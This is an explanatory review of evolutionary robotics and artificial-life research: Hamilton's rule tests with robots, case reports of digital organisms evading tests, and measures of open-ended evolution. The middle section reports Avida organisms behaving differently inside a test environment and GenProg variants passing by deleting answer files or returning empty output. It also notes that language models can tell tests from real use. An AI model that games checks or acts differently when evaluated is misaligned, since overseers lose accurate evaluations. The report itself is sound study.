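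Populations that signaled more reliably did not necessarily signal more. The total amount of light the robots emitted did not correlate significantly with relatedness. Among clones, populations that lit up more often were better at finding food (a correlation of 0.88), but among unrelated robots they were worse at it (−0.49). Researchers who study animals often use a signal's frequency to measure its honesty, which these results suggest can be misleading. In the robot experiments, researchers could measure reliability directly because they had access to everything the robots saw.

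In another version of the experiment, a robot lost 0.04 points for each 50 milliseconds its light was on. Relatedness had much the same effect on signal reliability and performance as it did without the penalty, so honest signaling didn't depend on a penalty for signaling.

### A numerical test of Hamilton's rule

The signaling experiments agree with Hamilton's rule, by which costly help spreads if relatedness times benefit exceeds cost. They don't test the rule quantitatively, because the cost of attracting a competitor depended on how crowded the food was and nobody had set it in advance. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, designed a task in which they could choose the cost and the benefit.

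Eight simulated robots, modeled on real ones two centimeters wide, pushed eight food items toward a white wall. When a robot delivered an item, an output of its neural network determined whether it kept the item or shared it. If it kept the item, it received a reward *c*. If it shared the item, it gave up *c* and received nothing, and the other seven robots divided a reward *b* equally. The more reward a robot collected from its own items and those that others shared, the more likely it was to pass on its genes.

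By Hamilton's rule, sharing should spread when relatedness is greater than *c*/*b*. For example, if keeping an item is worth 1 (*c*) and sharing it gives the others a total of 2 (*b*), relatedness has to exceed 0.5.

Waibel and colleagues combined five values of *c*/*b* with five levels of relatedness, which they again produced by mixing clones. Each of the 25 combinations had 20 populations of 1,600 robots, which evolved for 500 generations. Robots initially shared about half of the items they delivered. The rule predicts at which levels of relatedness sharing should disappear, stay near half on average, or become common:

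| *c*/*b* | Sharing should disappear | Selection should be neutral | Sharing should become common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | – | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75, 1 |
| 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 1 | – |

The observed thresholds matched the predictions in every row. Mutations preserved a little sharing where it should have disappeared, and a little selfishness where sharing should have taken over. Both effects were smaller when relatedness was further from the threshold, because selection was stronger there.

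The neutral combinations are the most precise part of the test, because the gaps between the other levels of relatedness are wide. In all four, the average level of sharing did not differ significantly from one half. Sharing also varied much more between populations than in the other combinations, with a standardized measure of variation of 0.204, compared with 0.018 above the threshold and 0.015 below it. This is what should happen if selection favors neither more nor less sharing and each population changes by chance.

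Waibel said in the Los Angeles Times' *Simulation upholds a theory of natural selection* (2011) that he was surprised by how closely the robots had followed the rule. Troy Day, a mathematical biologist who was not involved in the study, found the data convincing.

### Did the design guarantee the result?

MIT Technology Review reported the biologist Martin Nowak's view that the study "tells us nothing" about whether Hamilton's rule predicts correctly for real organisms, and added that he had written against the rule before. A more specific objection is that the rewards simply added up. A robot that shared an item always gave up *c* and the others always gained *b*, however many of them also shared. Under those conditions the rule applies to every item, and it would be surprising if selection produced anything else.

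van Veelen, in *Can Hamilton’s rule be violated?*, works out this point in general, without discussing the robots. If the effect of one individual's help doesn't depend on what others do, the rule can't fail. A meaningful test therefore needs costs and benefits that change with the behavior of others, as in one of van Veelen's games:

| | The other helps | The other doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for helping | 3 | 1.9 |
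| Payoff for not helping | 4.9 | 2 |

Helping a player who doesn't help back costs 0.1 and gives that player 2.9. If helpers are rare and relatedness is 0.05, *rb* is 0.145, which exceeds the cost, so the rule predicts that helping spreads. But a helper meets another helper only 5 percent of the time, so it averages 0.95 × 1.9 + 0.05 × 3, or 1.955. Everyone else gets 2, so helping dies out. The prediction fails because a player who is also helping gains only 1.1 from being helped, rather than 2.9.

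Biologists can avoid such failures by estimating *b* and *c* afterward, with a linear regression on how many offspring individuals left. The rule then always holds, whatever determines the number of offspring. Nowak, McAvoy and colleagues (2017) conclude in *The general form of Hamilton's rule makes no predictions* that no experiment can test this form of the rule. Their criticism doesn't apply to the robot experiment, because Waibel and colleagues chose the rewards beforehand. The populations could have missed the predicted thresholds, for example if the genes for good foraging had also made robots selfish.

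Waibel and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards simply added up, but reply that the robots violated other assumptions behind the original rule, which treats genes as acting separately and with small effects. To show this, they mutated single genes in thousands of evolved robots from two of the treatments. In nearly 60 percent of cases, the effect of a mutation depended on a second gene. More than 40 percent of mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter. A few mutations affected both foraging and sharing (54 of 3,961 in one treatment and 189 of 3,848 in the other).

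They also argue that interactions between genes within one robot are similar to interactions between the behaviors of different robots. This part of the reply is less persuasive, because complicated genetics can make it harder for selection to arrive at sharing but don't change how much fitness a robot gives up by sharing an item or how much others gain. The experiment is good evidence that the rule still works when the genetics are complicated, but it doesn't show whether the rule works when the value of helping depends on who else helps.

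An earlier Lausanne experiment did include such a situation, though with less precise results. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes groups of ten robots that could push small tokens alone or large ones together. A small token gave 1 point to the robot that pushed it. A large token, which needed at least two robots to push it, gave 1 point to every member of the group.

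*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, a later review, reports that unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots worked together on the large ones at a cost to themselves. The review describes this as quantitative confirmation of Hamilton's rule, but the exact thresholds come from the food-sharing experiment, where an item's value didn't depend on cooperation.

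The effect of relatedness also appears in simulations with pairs of robots that had no memory of earlier encounters. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* compares robots paired with clones to robots paired with random partners, in ten runs of 500 generations each. Helping became common between clones. Robots with random partners helped less often than they would have by accident if their partner had been invisible, so they had evolved to avoid helping.

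## Case reports: organisms that got round their experimenters' tests

Researchers choose what a simulation rewards and removes, and a population sometimes satisfies those rules in a way nobody intended. They usually fix the setup, start again and leave the episode out of the paper, so for years these stories spread mainly by word of mouth. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 of them from more than 50 researchers. The case most relevant to deception comes from Avida.

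### Ofria's test

The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms adapt to high mutation rates. They can adapt either by performing tasks that earn extra processor time, which lets them copy themselves faster, or by becoming more robust, so that mutations do less harm. Ofria wanted to study robustness separately, so he tried to stop the organisms from copying themselves faster.

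Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, ran the mutant alone in a test environment, and measured how fast it copied itself. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Ofria therefore expected copying rates to stop rising.

The rates stayed constant at first, then rose anyway. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment supplied the same input numbers every time, while the numbers in the main world varied. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's numbers. Because they made no copies in the test, the system didn't measure them as faster than their parents and kept them. In the main world, they copied themselves faster than their parents had.

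Ofria then gave the test random numbers from the same distribution as in the main world. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program can use random inputs to do this, for example by performing a task only if the first number it receives is odd. A mutant that performed a task half of the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could use the task to copy itself faster in the main world. The system tested organisms only when a mutation occurred, so exact copies of a mutant that passed weren't tested again.

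Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. Instead, he tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the population itself and deleted any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Ofria had earlier told the magazine Discover (2005) that the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test, whereas in the later version they stopped copying themselves. An organism that stops processing numbers loses its bonus and appears no faster than its parent, and one that stops copying appears sterile. Both would pass, because the system deleted only mutants that were faster than their parents. The explanation is the same in both versions, but the details are less certain than they would be in a published experiment.

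### Selection on a measured proxy

A proxy is something a researcher measures in place of what they want to know. Ofria wanted to know how fast a mutant would copy itself in the main world, and he measured how fast it did so in the test. The two rates can differ if an organism's behavior depends on anything that differs between the two environments. There are four possible combinations:

| | Fast in the main world | Slow in the main world |
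|---|---|---|
| Fast in the test | The system deletes it | The system deletes it |
| Slow or inactive in the test | It survives and spreads | It survives but doesn't spread |

The test removed organisms that copied fast everywhere, but fast copying was still just as advantageous in the main world. Only organisms that copied slowly in the test and fast outside it could both survive and spread. Without the test, stopping at particular numbers would not have benefited an organism.

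The organisms didn't need to understand any of this. A mutation only had to make copying depend on an input number. Other mutations could have made organisms stop at numbers common in the main world, but those organisms would have left fewer descendants, so selection kept the programs that happened to stop at the numbers used in the tests. The Z80 programs that stopped early only during tests arose in the same way.

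An organism's inactivity during the test was a deceptive signal because it misled the routine that chose which mutants to delete, and the organism benefited. Ofria told Discover that the organisms had tricked him and decided to "play dead."

Language models can also distinguish tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models in *EvalDetectBench* whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ofria's first organisms reacted to one fixed set of numbers, whereas these models could classify many kinds of conversation. This doesn't establish that the models behave differently when they recognize a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that telling models they were in a test made no significant difference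 to their behavior, but telling them what the test was measuring changed it substantially.

### Falling instead of walking

In Ofria's case, fitness was built in and the test was an extra filter, but a proxy can also fail when the experimenter assigns fitness with a score. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with neural networks that controlled their joints. To get them to walk, he scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds.

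The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they fell over. A tower that tips over moves its center sideways by about half its height, so a creature could raise its score just by being taller. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature collapse and settle before scoring began. After that, creatures evolved to crawl, hop and walk.

A corrected score can have a flaw of its own. Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jumped, and first scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters, but some produced tall towers that didn't move. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that started lowest. Some creatures scored almost ten times as high as before without jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin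 pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

Other creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics. Sims's simulator calculated motion in small time steps, using a simple method that became inaccurate when things moved fast. Some of his swimmers twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors accumulated and pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

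### Eating every other item

Organisms can also use the order of events in an experiment as a shortcut. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that could change during an agent's life, to study how learning one thing can erase another. The agents met several objects repeatedly and were rewarded for eating food and punished for eating poison. Which objects were poisonous changed at random in each generation, so an agent couldn't inherit the answer and had to learn it.

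Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what the agent sensed. The simulation always alternated food and poison, so an agent could succeed by eating every other item without identifying any of them. This no longer worked once the researchers randomized the order. As with the fixed numbers in Ofria's first test, the researchers had introduced a regularity without noticing it.

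### Programs that passed by doing nothing

The GenProg system uses evolution to repair faulty computer programs. It makes random changes to a program, runs each variant on a set of tests, and produces more offspring from those that pass more tests. In one project, the faulty program sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. It passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

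In another project, researchers scored programs by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One variant had deleted the files, and when the scoring routine found nothing to compare, it gave full marks to every program, including those that hadn't deleted anything.

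GenProg is also one of the few systems for which anyone has counted how often this happened. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in real software. Qi, Long and colleagues checked the repairs and found that it had correctly fixed only 2 (*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, 2015).

For 37 of the 55 defects, the reported repairs didn't give the right output on the test cases. Some tests had checked only whether the program ended without reporting an error. Of the 110 repairs that gave the right output on every test case, 104 amounted to removing part of the program, and some of these introduced new security flaws. Qi and colleagues then built a much simpler system that could only remove or bypass code, and it correctly fixed 3 of the defects.

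A likely reason is that wrong solutions greatly outnumber right ones. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard studied two later repair systems that don't use evolution. Typically, the systems could reach at most one correct repair for each defect, and incorrect repairs that passed every test were orders of magnitude more common. If there are 100 such repairs for each correct one, a search that picks at random from the passing repairs will choose a correct one about 1 percent of the time.

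These counts are better evidence about weak tests than about evolution. For most of the defects, the faulty program already passed every test except one, so GenProg had no partial successes to build on and its search could easily become random. When Qi and colleagues corrected the tests and added new ones that exposed the bad repairs, GenProg found no repairs for the defects it had previously got wrong. Lehman and colleagues, by contrast, report that in the cases they describe, correcting the score or forbidding certain behavior eventually led to working repairs.

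GenProg's developers defend some of the repairs that removed functions. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) accept that passing an incomplete set of tests never guarantees that a program is correct, but they argue that how much a lost function matters depends on how people use the software. In one of their studies, a repair closed a security hole in a web server but disabled one kind of text replacement. When they replayed past requests, the share of responses that changed was not significantly different from zero. Whether a repair counts as an exploit or a solution therefore depends partly on what the software's users needed, which the tests may not specify.

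### What anecdotes can establish

Lehman and colleagues built their collection by sending a call for stories to mailing lists on digital evolution and choosing what they called the "greatest hits" from the 90 submissions. People with a surprising story had a reason to reply, and nobody counted the experiments in which the organisms did what the researchers had hoped. The collection shows that populations can evolve to exploit a score or evade a test, but not how often they do.

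Ofria's case has the same limitation. Neither the collection nor the magazine article reports how many populations he ran, how many of them evolved to stop during the test, or how long this took. Still, one clear case is enough to refute the claim that a program must understand a test to behave differently in it.

Some of the stories also have little documentation. Lehman and colleagues report that some of the robots with blue lights lit up after finding food but drove behind it, where the others couldn't see them. Their only source is a personal communication, without numbers.

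The collection ends by claiming that surprises are common, and it describes a mismatch between the score and the researcher's goal as probably the most frequent kind. These claims are the impressions of experienced researchers and may well be right, but the organizers themselves suggest a survey to find out how often surprises occur.

Surprises can also favor cooperation. In a simulation called Aevol, digital organisms could release a substance that helped their neighbors. The researchers first set the simulation so that releasing it only slightly reduced an organism's chances of reproducing, which would let most populations evolve to release it, and then increased the penalty. Most populations quickly lost the genes for it, but some kept them, even when the researchers repeated the second stage many times. In those populations, the genes for helping often overlapped with genes the organism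 needed to survive, so a mutation that stopped the helping was likely to harm the organism too.

The number of exploits could be higher or lower than the stories suggest. Researchers rarely publish failed setups, and they can't report an exploit they never noticed. Ofria became suspicious only because copying rates rose when they should have stayed constant. Krcah's results looked very successful until he watched the creatures move.

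## Long runs: measuring whether evolution stagnates

Krcah could learn what his creatures were doing by watching them, but nobody can watch every organism in a run of several billion instructions. Researchers therefore have to measure whether evolution is still producing anything new. Evolution is open-ended if it keeps producing new or more complex adaptations. When a simulation keeps running but produces no new kinds of adaptation, its evolution has stagnated.

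### Tierra's long runs

The simplest thing to track in Tierra is genome length, which Ray did in runs of up to 2.86 billion instructions that favored neither small nor large organisms. At first, organisms 80 to 90 instructions long dominated, close to the ancestor's length. This period lasted between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, depending on the run. Then, within 1 or 2 million instructions, organisms about 400 to 800 instructions long took over. Ray never saw these populations move on to smaller or substantially larger sizes.

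Within the new range, programs of one or two sizes would dominate for a long time and then lose that dominance. In the most chaotic periods, many self-copying programs coexisted, but none produced offspring that matched it even in length. Eventually, programs of a few sizes that copied themselves faithfully took over again.

When Ray set the system to favor large organisms, genomes usually grew steadily until they leveled off in the upper hundreds of instructions. In one run they passed 23,000 and seemed likely to keep growing. But the system rewarded length in this run, and a long genome can consist mostly of code that does nothing.

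Better evidence of a late adaptation comes from a run that lasted 15 billion instructions. The ancestor copies itself in a loop of six steps. Four of them copy one instruction, reduce the count of instructions left, and advance two addresses. The other two check whether the count has reached zero and jump back to the start. An organism alive at the end of the run did the four copying steps three times before each check and jump, so it needed 14 steps to copy three instructions, where the ancestor needed 18. Programmers use the same technique, called loop unrolling. Ray didn't examine the rest of the run in detail, so we don't know when the improvement evolved.

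This organism was better at copying itself, which the ancestor could already do. Tierra never went on to produce a series of new abilities. Taylor, Bedau and colleagues report in *Open-Ended Evolution* (2016) that every run eventually reached a state in which only neutral variations appeared. According to Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, new types that appeared after the first parasites mostly drove older ones extinct instead of living on something that no other organism used, so the population's diversity didn't grow.

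### Counting how long things last

Genome length can't distinguish turnover from progress. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed a measure that can, based on the idea that useful innovations tend to last. The researcher first chooses what to follow, such as genotypes (exact genetic sequences), and calls these the components. A component's activity, *a*, is the number of time steps it has existed so far, and it drops to zero if the component dies out. If *D* is the diversity, meaning the number of components present, then

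mean activity = (sum of *a* over all components present) / *D*,

new activity = (sum of *a* over components with *a* between *a*₀ and *a*₁) / *D*.

The limits *a*₀ and *a*₁ select components that are still fairly new but have lasted long enough that luck is probably not the reason.

To find out how long a genotype can survive by luck, Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" with the same mutation rate alongside the main simulation. Whenever an organism was born in the main simulation, a random member of the shadow population reproduced, and whenever one died, a random member of the shadow died. A genotype in the shadow could therefore grow old only by chance. They set *a*₀ and *a*₁ just below and above the age at which a genotype was equally likely to have come from either population, and subtracted the shadow's activity from that of the main simulation.

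For example, suppose that genotypes in the shadow never last more than 4 steps and have an average age of 2. The researcher counts a genotype as newly successful if its age is between 5 and 7. After 10 steps, the real world has four genotypes, aged 10, 6, 2 and 1. Their mean activity is 4.75, which is 2.75 above the shadow's. Only one genotype is in the window, so new activity is 6/4, or 1.5. Here are three ways the world might look ten steps later, if the shadow's figures stay the same:

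| World at step 20 | Ages of the genotypes | Diversity | Mean activity above the shadow's | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One old survivor | 20, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Turnover | 10, 6, 2, 1 | 4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| Expansion | 10, 10, 6, 6, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 8 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

The first world has stagnated, and its mean activity rose only because the survivor got older. The second keeps producing successful genotypes, but they replace earlier ones. In the third, successful genotypes accumulate.

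Bedau and colleagues sorted systems into three classes by their long-term trends. Class 1 systems have no more adaptive activity than their shadows. Class 2 systems keep producing new activity, but their diversity is bounded, as in the world with turnover. Class 3 systems also keep producing new activity, and their diversity grows without bound, as it would in the third world if that world kept expanding. The world with one old survivor fits none of the classes. Bedau and colleagues had seen similar patterns, but those systems always fell into one of the three classes once they were run long enough and properly compared with a shadow.

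Here, a quantity is "unbounded" if its highest value so far grows at least in proportion to time. A quantity that grew with the square root of time would count as bounded, even though it would have no upper limit.

### Echo and the fossil record

Bedau and colleagues applied the method to Echo, a world designed by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents gather resources, fight, trade and exchange genetic material. They varied the mutation rate, how often agents interacted, and how many resources an agent used up to stay alive. With almost no mutation, a single genotype filled the world. With mutation near its maximum, nearly every child differed from its parent, so children couldn't inherit their parents' success. Echo was in class 1 in both cases. At intermediate mutation rates, it reached class 2 if agents interacted often and used up a fairly large amount of resources to stay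 alive. It never reached class 3, because diversity always leveled off.

For comparison, Bedau and colleagues used two databases of fossils from the Cambrian period onward, one with 7,111 families of all kinds of organisms and the other with 3,358 families of marine animals. Diversity kept growing despite mass extinctions, which put life on Earth in class 3. The fossil data had no shadow, so they assumed that any family that left fossils must have been well adapted.

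The comparison is uneven because it sets families of species against single genotypes. Also, more fossils are available from recent periods than from older ones, which makes diversity seem to grow faster than it did. Maley's more basic objection is that Earth is finite, so its diversity must have a ceiling too. But living things use only a small part of the sunlight that reaches the planet, so life may still be in its growth phase, whereas simulated worlds usually fill up early. Class 3 might then describe any system that hasn't reached its limits yet.

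Other artificial worlds also had bounded diversity. Taylor and colleagues list Evita, which resembles Tierra, and Cosmos, where organisms had to collect and store energy. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* also reports bounded diversity in Ecolab, a simulated ecosystem, and attributes it to the way mutation there preserves the connections between species. Bedau and colleagues suspected in 1998 that no existing artificial system was in class 3.

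### Can a trivial system pass?

Maley built a series of toy models to find out what it takes to reach the unbounded class. In one, every cell of a 256-by-256 grid held a host with a fixed 32-bit string. Parasites, also 32-bit strings, spread outward from the center, and a parasite could displace a neighbor if it matched the neighbor's host at least as well. Maley stopped each run when parasites occupied half the grid. Until then, diversity and mean activity grew, and new genotypes kept passing the age threshold.

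Maley classified this model as unbounded but thought nobody would be satisfied with it as an example of open-ended evolution. The modeler had supplied all the places to live in advance, and nothing the parasites did could surprise anyone.

In a second model, the hosts evolved too. Diversity grew again, but genotypes had lower mean activity than in the shadow, because any successful mutation soon provoked a response that made it useless. A measure based on age can therefore miss fast adaptation, as in arms races like those between hosts and parasites in Tierra.

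Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006) rejects both results. The first model had less new activity than its shadow, the second had lower mean activity than its shadow, and Maley examined both models only while they were filling up. Maley expected new activity in the first model to overtake the shadow's eventually, but this was an extrapolation.

### Geb

The case for Channon's own system, Geb, is stronger. Up to 400 agents live on a 20-by-20 grid. Each has a neural network that develops during its life according to rules in its genes and takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. An agent can turn, move forward, or mate with or kill the agent in front of it. Geb assigns no score, so an agent's success depends entirely on what it and the others do.

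In every run, the first species to dominate turned in tight circles while trying to kill and mate, and its members kept one another moving with their signals. Then "rebels" evolved, which picked up these signals, turned toward the circling agents and attacked them. Later networks were too complicated for Channon to work out what the agents were doing.

The components in this test were the genetic rules that had shaped an agent's network. Channon left out the parts of each rule that could most easily mutate without effect. Limits on network and population size kept diversity bounded, so Geb could reach the unbounded class only if mean activity kept growing. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned this possibility but never observed it. Channon first reported in *Passing the ALife test* (2001) that Geb met this condition. In a typical run of 6 million time steps, mean activity climbed far above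 the shadow's, and new rules kept becoming established.

Channon responded by looking for weaknesses in the test. One was its use of the mean, which a single old component can keep raising indefinitely. In the toy world with one old survivor, if only the survivor's age changed between steps 20 and 30, the mean age would rise from 6.5 to 9 while the median stayed at 2.5. But when Channon used the median, it grew in Geb's shadow as well, and the comparison was inconclusive.

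The other weakness was that after millions of steps of random selection, the shadow no longer resembled the population it was supposed to be a control for. Channon therefore replaced it with a fresh copy of the real population every 1,000 steps. A rule gained a point if it survived to the next count only in the real population and lost a point if it survived only in the shadow. If it survived in both, its score didn't change. In 20 new runs, no rule's score fell as low as −30, so Channon treated scores above 30 as too high to be plausibly explained by luck.

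Geb passed this version too. In typical runs, the median kept growing and new rules kept reaching a score of 30. But three of the 20 runs effectively ended in extinction, and two stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon attributes these failures to the small population, which had room for only one or two species at a time.

Geb's success could reflect a weakness in the test. Andrew Stout and Lee Spector tried to get deliberately unlifelike systems to pass the revised test and failed, which suggests that false passes aren't easy to produce. But Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox* (2019), point out that the median has a weakness similar to the mean's. If more than half of the components persist unchanged, the median grows forever, even if the rest only replace one another. Geb is good evidence that useful genetic rules can keep accumulating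 in an artificial world, but much weaker evidence that new kinds of behavior kept appearing, because nobody could identify them.

### More than one kind of open-endedness

In July 2015, researchers met in York to compare their definitions. Taylor and colleagues report that the participants agreed that there is more than one kind of open-ended evolution, and that researchers should distinguish what an observer can see a system do from the causes that might explain it. For example, an observer can see that a system continues to produce new adaptations, and a large population is a possible cause.

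The participants described two broad groups of observable signs. The first is ongoing novelty, which includes new adaptations, new kinds of organisms and new ways of evolving. It also includes major transitions, in which organisms that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger organism, as cells did in the first animals. The second is ongoing growth in complexity, either in the most complex organisms or in the relationships between organisms, such as food webs.

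Each can occur without the other. If selection favors longer strings of bits, evolution produces new and better-adapted strings forever, but the result is trivial. Channon thought the definition of open-ended evolution shouldn't include growing complexity, because researchers could then no longer ask whether open-ended evolution causes complexity to grow. Others considered major transitions the most important sign of open-ended evolution. These transitions can't continue forever in a finite world, since each one produces larger organisms and leaves room for fewer of them.

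Most of the systems discussed at York produced new adaptations within a range of possibilities that the researchers could describe beforehand. It was less clear whether any had produced an adaptation outside such a range. Activity statistics are poorly suited to settling this, because the researcher must choose which components to count before measuring. If the components are cells, the statistics won't directly count the first multicellular body, though Bedau and colleagues expected such a change to show up as a burst of activity among the cells.

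### Measuring degrees instead of classes

Dolson and colleagues think it is more useful to ask how open-ended a system is than whether it belongs to the top class. Their toolbox, MODES, replaces the shadow with a simpler filter. The researcher marks every organism at one moment, waits a set number of generations, and counts only the components that still have living descendants.

The length of the wait matters. Without selection, a population of *N* asexual organisms typically takes about 2*N* generations to consist entirely of descendants of one original member, or about 400 generations for 200 organisms. Selection shortens this time considerably, and in one set of tests Dolson and colleagues waited only *N* generations. Some components can still pass the filter by luck.

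MODES then takes four measurements of the components that pass:

| Measure | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Components that weren't there at the previous count | A population that alternates between two genotypes keeps scoring 1 |
| Novelty | Components that have never passed the filter before | The same population scores 0 once both have appeared |
| Complexity | The largest number of useful sites in any genome | A genome of 100 instructions scores 30 if 30 of them matter |
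| Ecology | How many components there are and how evenly they are represented | Four equally common genotypes score 2; if one makes up 97 percent and the others 1 percent each, the score is 0.24 |

To find out whether an instruction matters, the researcher replaces it with a blank and checks whether the organism's fitness falls. This can undercount the useful instructions in robust genomes. If an organism has two copies of a useful piece of code, blanking either one does no harm, so neither is counted.

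Dolson and colleagues also criticize judging by eye from a graph whether a quantity is bounded. They recommend fitting several curves to the data and checking whether the best-fitting one has a limit. Researchers who did this for a long-running *E. coli* experiment found that fitness followed a curve with no limit.

### Judgments of the record in 2025 and 2026

In 2019, Dolson and colleagues described a consensus that the field was "not particularly close" to building a fully open-ended system. In *A speciation simulation partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) similarly write, citing Karelin (2025), that no artificial life system seems to have matched the biosphere. They name Geb as one of the few programs that have shown signs of open-endedness.

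Their own results depended heavily on the comparison with a shadow. In their simulation, agents on a 50-by-50 grid eat one another, reproduce by cloning, and inherit traits such as speed and maximum age. The components were particular values of these traits, such as a speed of 3. They ran the simulation 20 times for 2 million steps each. Before the comparison with a shadow, total activity seemed to grow without bound in 8 runs and level off in 4, and the other 8 were unclear. When they applied Channon's revised method, none of the runs passed. New activity was almost always zero, and the scores became negative, meaning that trait values survived better under random selection than under natural selection.

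This result doesn't prove that the simulation stagnated. de Pinho and Sinapayen judged the curves by eye, and they note that whole organisms or species might have passed the test that single trait values failed. Maley's objection may also apply, since a trait value that is useful only briefly scores low on any measure of persistence.

Whether anyone has achieved open-endedness depends on which kind is meant. If passing a statistical test for accumulating adaptations is enough, Channon achieved it with Geb. Taylor and colleagues also list a simulated ecosystem by Pichler that passed the original test, though they knew of no attempt to apply the revised one. In Avida's default environment, early results showed fitness still rising. Complexity is a separate measure, and it did reach a plateau in the Avida experiments with parasites and nine logic functions.

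Some participants at York, including Simon McGregor, thought researchers should assume artificial worlds are open-ended unless there is evidence against it, because the worlds might just need more time and space. Others believed the existing worlds lacked something essential. A single stagnant run can't settle this disagreement, because a larger world might have kept going. David Ackley, another participant, proposed the more useful test of enlarging a world's memory or population each time it reaches a ceiling and seeing whether the ceiling rises. Early unpublished results from 2008 suggested that the diversity of components in Geb might keep rising in this way.

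## Why complexity stopped growing

Researchers who think artificial worlds need more than time and space have proposed several missing ingredients. More than one proposal could be right, since different worlds can stagnate for different reasons. Researchers can test each proposal by adding the ingredient and seeing whether complexity grows further.

### Missing stepping stones

A complex ability needs many parts, and mutation is very unlikely to produce them all at once, so evolution has to reach it through simpler abilities that are already useful. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested this idea in Avida with EQU, the hardest of the nine logic functions.

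Each population began with 3,600 identical organisms that could copy themselves but couldn't perform any logic function. Performing one made an organism run faster, by a factor of 2 for the easiest functions and 32 for EQU. The researchers then changed which functions earned a reward:

| Functions with a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
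| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

No single stepping stone was essential. EQU evolved at least once in each of 36 experiments that removed the rewards for one or two simpler functions. But it never evolved when none of the simpler functions earned a reward. Those populations produced more genotypes than the ones with all nine rewards, 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of 50 instructions, so a few million extra attempts made no difference.

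In one population, the researchers traced every mutation that led to EQU. The first organism to perform it had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them for EQU. Simpler functions also used 22 of those 35. The final mutation changed one instruction. The mutation before it had disabled NAND and cut the organism's fitness by more than half, but EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed that earlier mutation.

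Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, point out that such detours depend on Avida's high mutation rate. Suppose a harmful mutation arises at rate *μ*₁ and reduces fitness by a fraction *s*. It lasts about 1/*s* generations, and in each one a second mutation that makes it advantageous can arise at rate *μ*₂. Such pairs therefore become established at a rate of about *μ*₁*μ*₂/*s*, compared with *μ*₁ for a single helpful mutation. If *μ*₂ is 0.0025, Avida's rate per instruction copied, and the first mutation halves fitness, pairs are 200 times rarer than single mutations. If *μ*₂ is a thousand times lower, they are 200,000 times rarer. Evolution in a world with more accurate copying would depend even more on mutations that are immediately useful.

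Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the steps toward EQU. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. This is a good defense of their conclusion that complex functions can evolve, but it points to a limit of Avida, where the useful steps come from a list the researchers wrote. In the population they traced, organisms eventually performed all nine functions on that list. They could still evolve to copy themselves more efficiently, but Avida would not have rewarded a tenth function.

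A world that rewards a fixed list of abilities stops rewarding new ones once organisms have everything on the list, and a longer list only delays this. Evolution can stall sooner if the listed abilities are too far apart for organisms to get from one to the next. Organisms that create new opportunities or threats for each other, as Avida's parasites did, can make unlisted abilities useful as steps toward more complex ones.

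### Too few possible organisms

*Cardinality Leap for Open-Ended Evolution* (Sayama, 2018) argues that evolution can also run out of new types of organism. If the number of possible types is finite, one that no other can beat will eventually appear and take over. Sayama's solution is to let types combine, because the number of combinations grows very quickly. A thousand types can form 500,500 pairs and more than 167 million groups of three.

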